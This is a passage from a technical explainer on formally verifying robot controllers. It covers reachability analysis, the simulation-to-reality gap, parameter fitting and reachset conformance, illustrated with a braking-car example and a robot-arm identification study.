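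Disturbances can cause a less obvious error, because a stepped model usually holds them constant during each step. Suppose a joint at rest is subject to an unknown acceleration of up to 1 rad/s² in either direction for 0.1 seconds. If the acceleration is constant and not zero, the joint is still moving at the end. If it is 1 rad/s² for the first half and −1 rad/s² for the second, the joint ends at rest, 0.0025 radians from where it started. The stepped model can't reach that state. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, show that for linear systems the stepped reachable set always lies inside the continuous one, so it can be too small. They therefore let disturbances vary within a step when they verify a controller.

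### Rounding

The double-precision number nearest to 1/3 is too small by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. If an interval tool uses that number as an upper limit, 1/3 lies outside the interval. Some tools, such as the Matlab toolbox INTLAB, prevent this by rounding outwards, but the 2024 version of immrax did not, as Harapanahalli and colleagues stated.

Rounding errors are usually far smaller than the other errors, but a simulation can amplify them. If the distance between trajectories doubles at every step, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 in 53 steps. Rounding can also change which branch a program takes. If a car's exact speed is 10.5 m/s and rounding raises it slightly, the version of `stop` with brake fade returns 13.8 m instead of 11.0 m. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding would keep both possibilities.

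### Sources of the reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and an engineer can't measure it by analysing the code. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which is how much better or worse a particular policy does in simulation. They sort the sources of the reality gap into four groups:

- Dynamics. Besides the rigid links and simplified contact that most simulators assume, the values for mass and friction may be wrong, and real parts wear out and heat up.
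- Perception. Many simulators add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to sensor readings. Real noise varies with motion, temperature and lighting, and successive errors are often related.
- Actuation. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque instantly. Real motors lag and have dead zones, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter commands in ways that the engineer can't inspect.
- System design. Real messages arrive late or get lost, and real robots often have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that the simulator leaves out.

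Many differences between a simulator and the real robot come from missing equations rather than wrong parameter values. An engineer who verifies the simulated robot for every friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.9 still hasn't covered a motor delay that the simulator leaves out.

### Fitting parameters with derivatives

An engineer can reduce the gap between the simulator and the robot by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting its parameters to minimize the squared difference between the simulated and recorded motion. A differentiable simulator computes the gradient of this difference with respect to the parameters.

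Suppose a real car stops in 11 m from 10 m/s. With b = 5, the original version of `stop` predicts 10 m, and its derivative with respect to b is −2, so b must fall by about 0.5 to add the missing metre. At b = 4.5 the program predicts 11.11 m and the derivative is −2.47, so the next guess is 4.545, which gives 11.00 m. Paulus and colleagues recovered the size of a tossed cube in this way.

Derivatives can also show what the data don't determine. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where high resistance could come from a heavy block, high friction or both. At a slow, steady speed, the pushing force is μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and m the mass. A 2 kg block with μ = 0.3 and a 3 kg block with μ = 0.2 both need 5.9 N. The force's derivatives with respect to mass and friction have the same ratio in every such recording, so the data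 determine only the product of the two. But if the robot lets go of the blocks at 1 m/s, the first slides 17 cm before stopping and the second 25 cm.

Simulation-based inference deals with this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over the parameter values that could explain the data. It still relies on the simulator's equations being adequate for some choice of parameters. If they aren't, researchers can train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions, as they have done for the aerodynamic forces on fast quadrotors.

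### Why a better fit is not a bound

Fitting a simulator usually minimizes an average error, but a safety proof depends on the largest one. Suppose a simulated robot is off by 1 cm at 990 time steps and by 20 cm at the other ten. The root-mean-square error is only 2.2 cm, but a 20 cm error may cause a collision.

Even a perfect fit supports the model only under the recorded conditions. Suppose the real car has b = 5 and its brakes fade above 10.5 m/s, but the engineer's model has no fade. Recordings at 8, 9 and 10 m/s match the model exactly. At 11 m/s, the model predicts a stopping distance of 12.1 m, but the real car needs 15.1 m.

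If the engineer adds a recording at 11 m/s and fits b again by least squares, b comes out at about 4.53. The model now predicts 13.4 m at that speed, which is still 1.8 m too short. Its predictions at the other three speeds have become too long, so no single value of b can match all four recordings.

A range of braking strengths b can match all four recordings. Taken one at a time, the recordings imply values of 5, 5, 5 and 4. If b can be anything from 4 to 5, the model gives a distance between 12.1 and 15.1 m at 11 m/s, which includes the recorded distance. The ranges at the other speeds also include the distances recorded there.

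### Reachset conformance

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have applied this idea to robots. A model is reachset conformant if, at every moment, its reachable set contains everything the real system could do. This is enough to transfer a safety result to the robot, because if the model's reachable set contains no unsafe state, the robot is never in one.

A model can be useful for safety without being accurate. *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a model in which a pedestrian can accelerate in any direction up to a fixed limit. The model is a poor predictor of where anyone will walk, but if the limit is right, a robot can use the model to make sure it has stopped before a pedestrian could reach it. Liu and colleagues checked the model against video of real pedestrians. In dense crowds, the robot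 reached its goals 1.4 to 3.5 times faster with the resulting method than with methods based on a safety standard.

Some other properties don't transfer. In tests on simulated pendulums by Lützow and colleagues, reachset-conformant models covered 99% of new recordings when each moment counted separately, but couldn't reproduce any of those recordings as a single trajectory. Reachset conformance is enough to show that a robot never enters a forbidden area, but not that it always leaves a doorway within five seconds of entering it. Proving the second property requires trace conformance, in which one choice of disturbances has to reproduce a whole recording.

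Stability in the simulator doesn't guarantee stability on the robot either. Liu and colleagues found that when their model of a robot arm was too simple, their optimizer chose controllers that would have made the real arm unstable. They recommend running the robot with each new controller, adding the recordings to the data, and repeating this until the new recordings already fit the model.

### Finding the ranges for a robot arm

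In 2018, Liu and Althoff, in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots*, presented the first such model of a real robot arm, a Schunk LWA-4P with six joints. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Measure the arm's gravity load, friction and inertia to build a model without uncertainty.
2. Simplify the model. Their computer couldn't derive a symbolic formula for the accelerations of an arm with more than four joints. They instead ran the usual numerical algorithm on overloaded numbers that carry Taylor polynomials, and found that a linear model was accurate enough.
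3. Record the arm's motion. They took motor torques from 38 random movements, with four starting points in each, which gave 152 tests of up to five seconds. They ran each test 15 times without feedback, so that differences between runs could build up.
4. Find the smallest ranges for the starting position, starting speed and motor torque that make the reachable set contain all 2,280 recordings.

For a linear model, the last step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Suppose a joint's starting angle is uncertain by s and its acceleration by a. After t seconds, the joint can be off by up to s + at²/2. If the largest recorded errors are 0.003, 0.5 and 1.8 radians after 0, 1 and 2 seconds, the constraints are

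s ≥ 0.003, s + a/2 ≥ 0.5, s + 2a ≥ 1.8

Minimizing the total width at the three times gives s = 0.067 and a = 0.867. This s is 22 times the recorded starting error, because a slightly wider start allows a smaller a, which narrows the later sets.

The ranges therefore aren't measurements of physical quantities. For the arm's first joint, the range for the starting speed extended to 1.21 rad/s, about the joint's maximum speed, which is very unlikely to have been the real uncertainty. The ranges also depend on which outputs the model has to cover. For the second joint, the torque range was −2.3 to 7.2 N·m when the model had to cover position and speed, but only −0.8 to 1.0 N·m for position alone. An engineer who needs to verify only where the arm can be should leave speed out of the outputs to be covered.

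Liu and Althoff held each disturbance constant over time when fitting the ranges. This makes the reachable set too small, which would be dangerous in a safety proof. But in fitting it errs on the safe side, because the ranges must be wider for the smaller set to contain the same recordings.

The experiment also showed that joint temperature, which the model didn't include, was one of the main reasons repeated runs differed. Adding such effects can make the ranges much smaller. When Liu and colleagues compared models of increasing detail on the same type of arm, including the communication delay and the software that estimates joint speed made the reachable sets 10 to 16 times smaller. A better model is therefore useful for verification, even though the fit alone gives no bound. Later work, such as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024), extends the method to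 nonlinear models and to models learned entirely from data.

### What a finite set of recordings can show

Reachset conformance covers everything the robot could do, but an engineer can check only the motions that were recorded. Liu states that passing such a check is not a formal proof. The 2018 experiment checked the model against the same recordings that had determined the ranges, so passing is little evidence about new motions.

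Lützow and colleagues bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model. If the method adjusts the sizes of d ranges to cover n independent recordings, this probability is on average at most d/(n + 1). Their pendulum has d = 5, so 500 recordings give a bound of 1%. As with the 3/N rule for simulated tests, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, but real runs can't be done by the thousand in parallel on a graphics processor. With d = 5, a bound of one in a million takes about five million recordings. At five seconds each, recording them on one robot would take 289 days without a break.

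They also used recordings from a KUKA industrial robot. Models fitted to 200 half-second stretches of motion covered about 98% of new stretches, slightly more than the guaranteed average of 97%. This supports the theory but is a weak basis for a safety claim. If successive stretches were independent, the robot would leave its predicted set about once every 25 seconds. That wouldn't necessarily cause an accident, but the safety proof wouldn't apply at those moments. An engineer can widen the ranges further, but would then be able to prove less.

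The bound also assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the recordings, so a heavier load or a worn gearbox can invalidate it. Liu suggests checking conformance while the robot operates and triggering a fail-safe action when a measurement falls outside the predicted set. This limits the danger, but the robot has already left the set by the time the fail-safe action starts, and stopping it safely depends on a model of its braking.

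Recordings of separate parts can support claims about a whole machine. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that connecting reachset-conformant models of the parts gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole. For a machine with five parts and four versions of each, an engineer can analyse 20 parts instead of 1,024 complete machines. They demonstrate the method on a test bench for car brakes.

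### Exact analysis of a wrong model

One objection to white-box analysis is that a proof about a wrong model can create false confidence. For the model without brake fade, with b = 5, interval analysis proves that no car travelling at 11 m/s or less needs more than 12.1 m to stop. The proof is correct, but the real car needs three metres more. People may also trust a proof more than a set of tests, and so be less inclined to check the model.

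Black-box tests of the same program have the same problem, because a million runs would never return more than 12.1 m. In a real example, the original policy for RADIUM's model car failed much more often on the track than in simulation.

The objection is stronger when the white-box tool needs a simplified model, such as Liu and Althoff's linear arm or RADIUM's basic renderer, while the black-box tester runs the most realistic simulator available. Each simplification can add to the mismatch with the real robot, and comparing the simplified model with the realistic simulator doesn't reveal errors that both share.

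On the other hand, reachability analysis can make better use of a measured mismatch than random testing can. Once the engineer has used recordings to set a range for each disturbance, the analysis covers every combination within those ranges, while random tests may miss the worst one. A large mismatch widens the ranges and makes the proof fail. For example, if the car has to stop within 13 m from 11 m/s, the fitted model with b = 5 passes both the proof and the tests, but the model with b between 4 and 5 correctly fails the proof.
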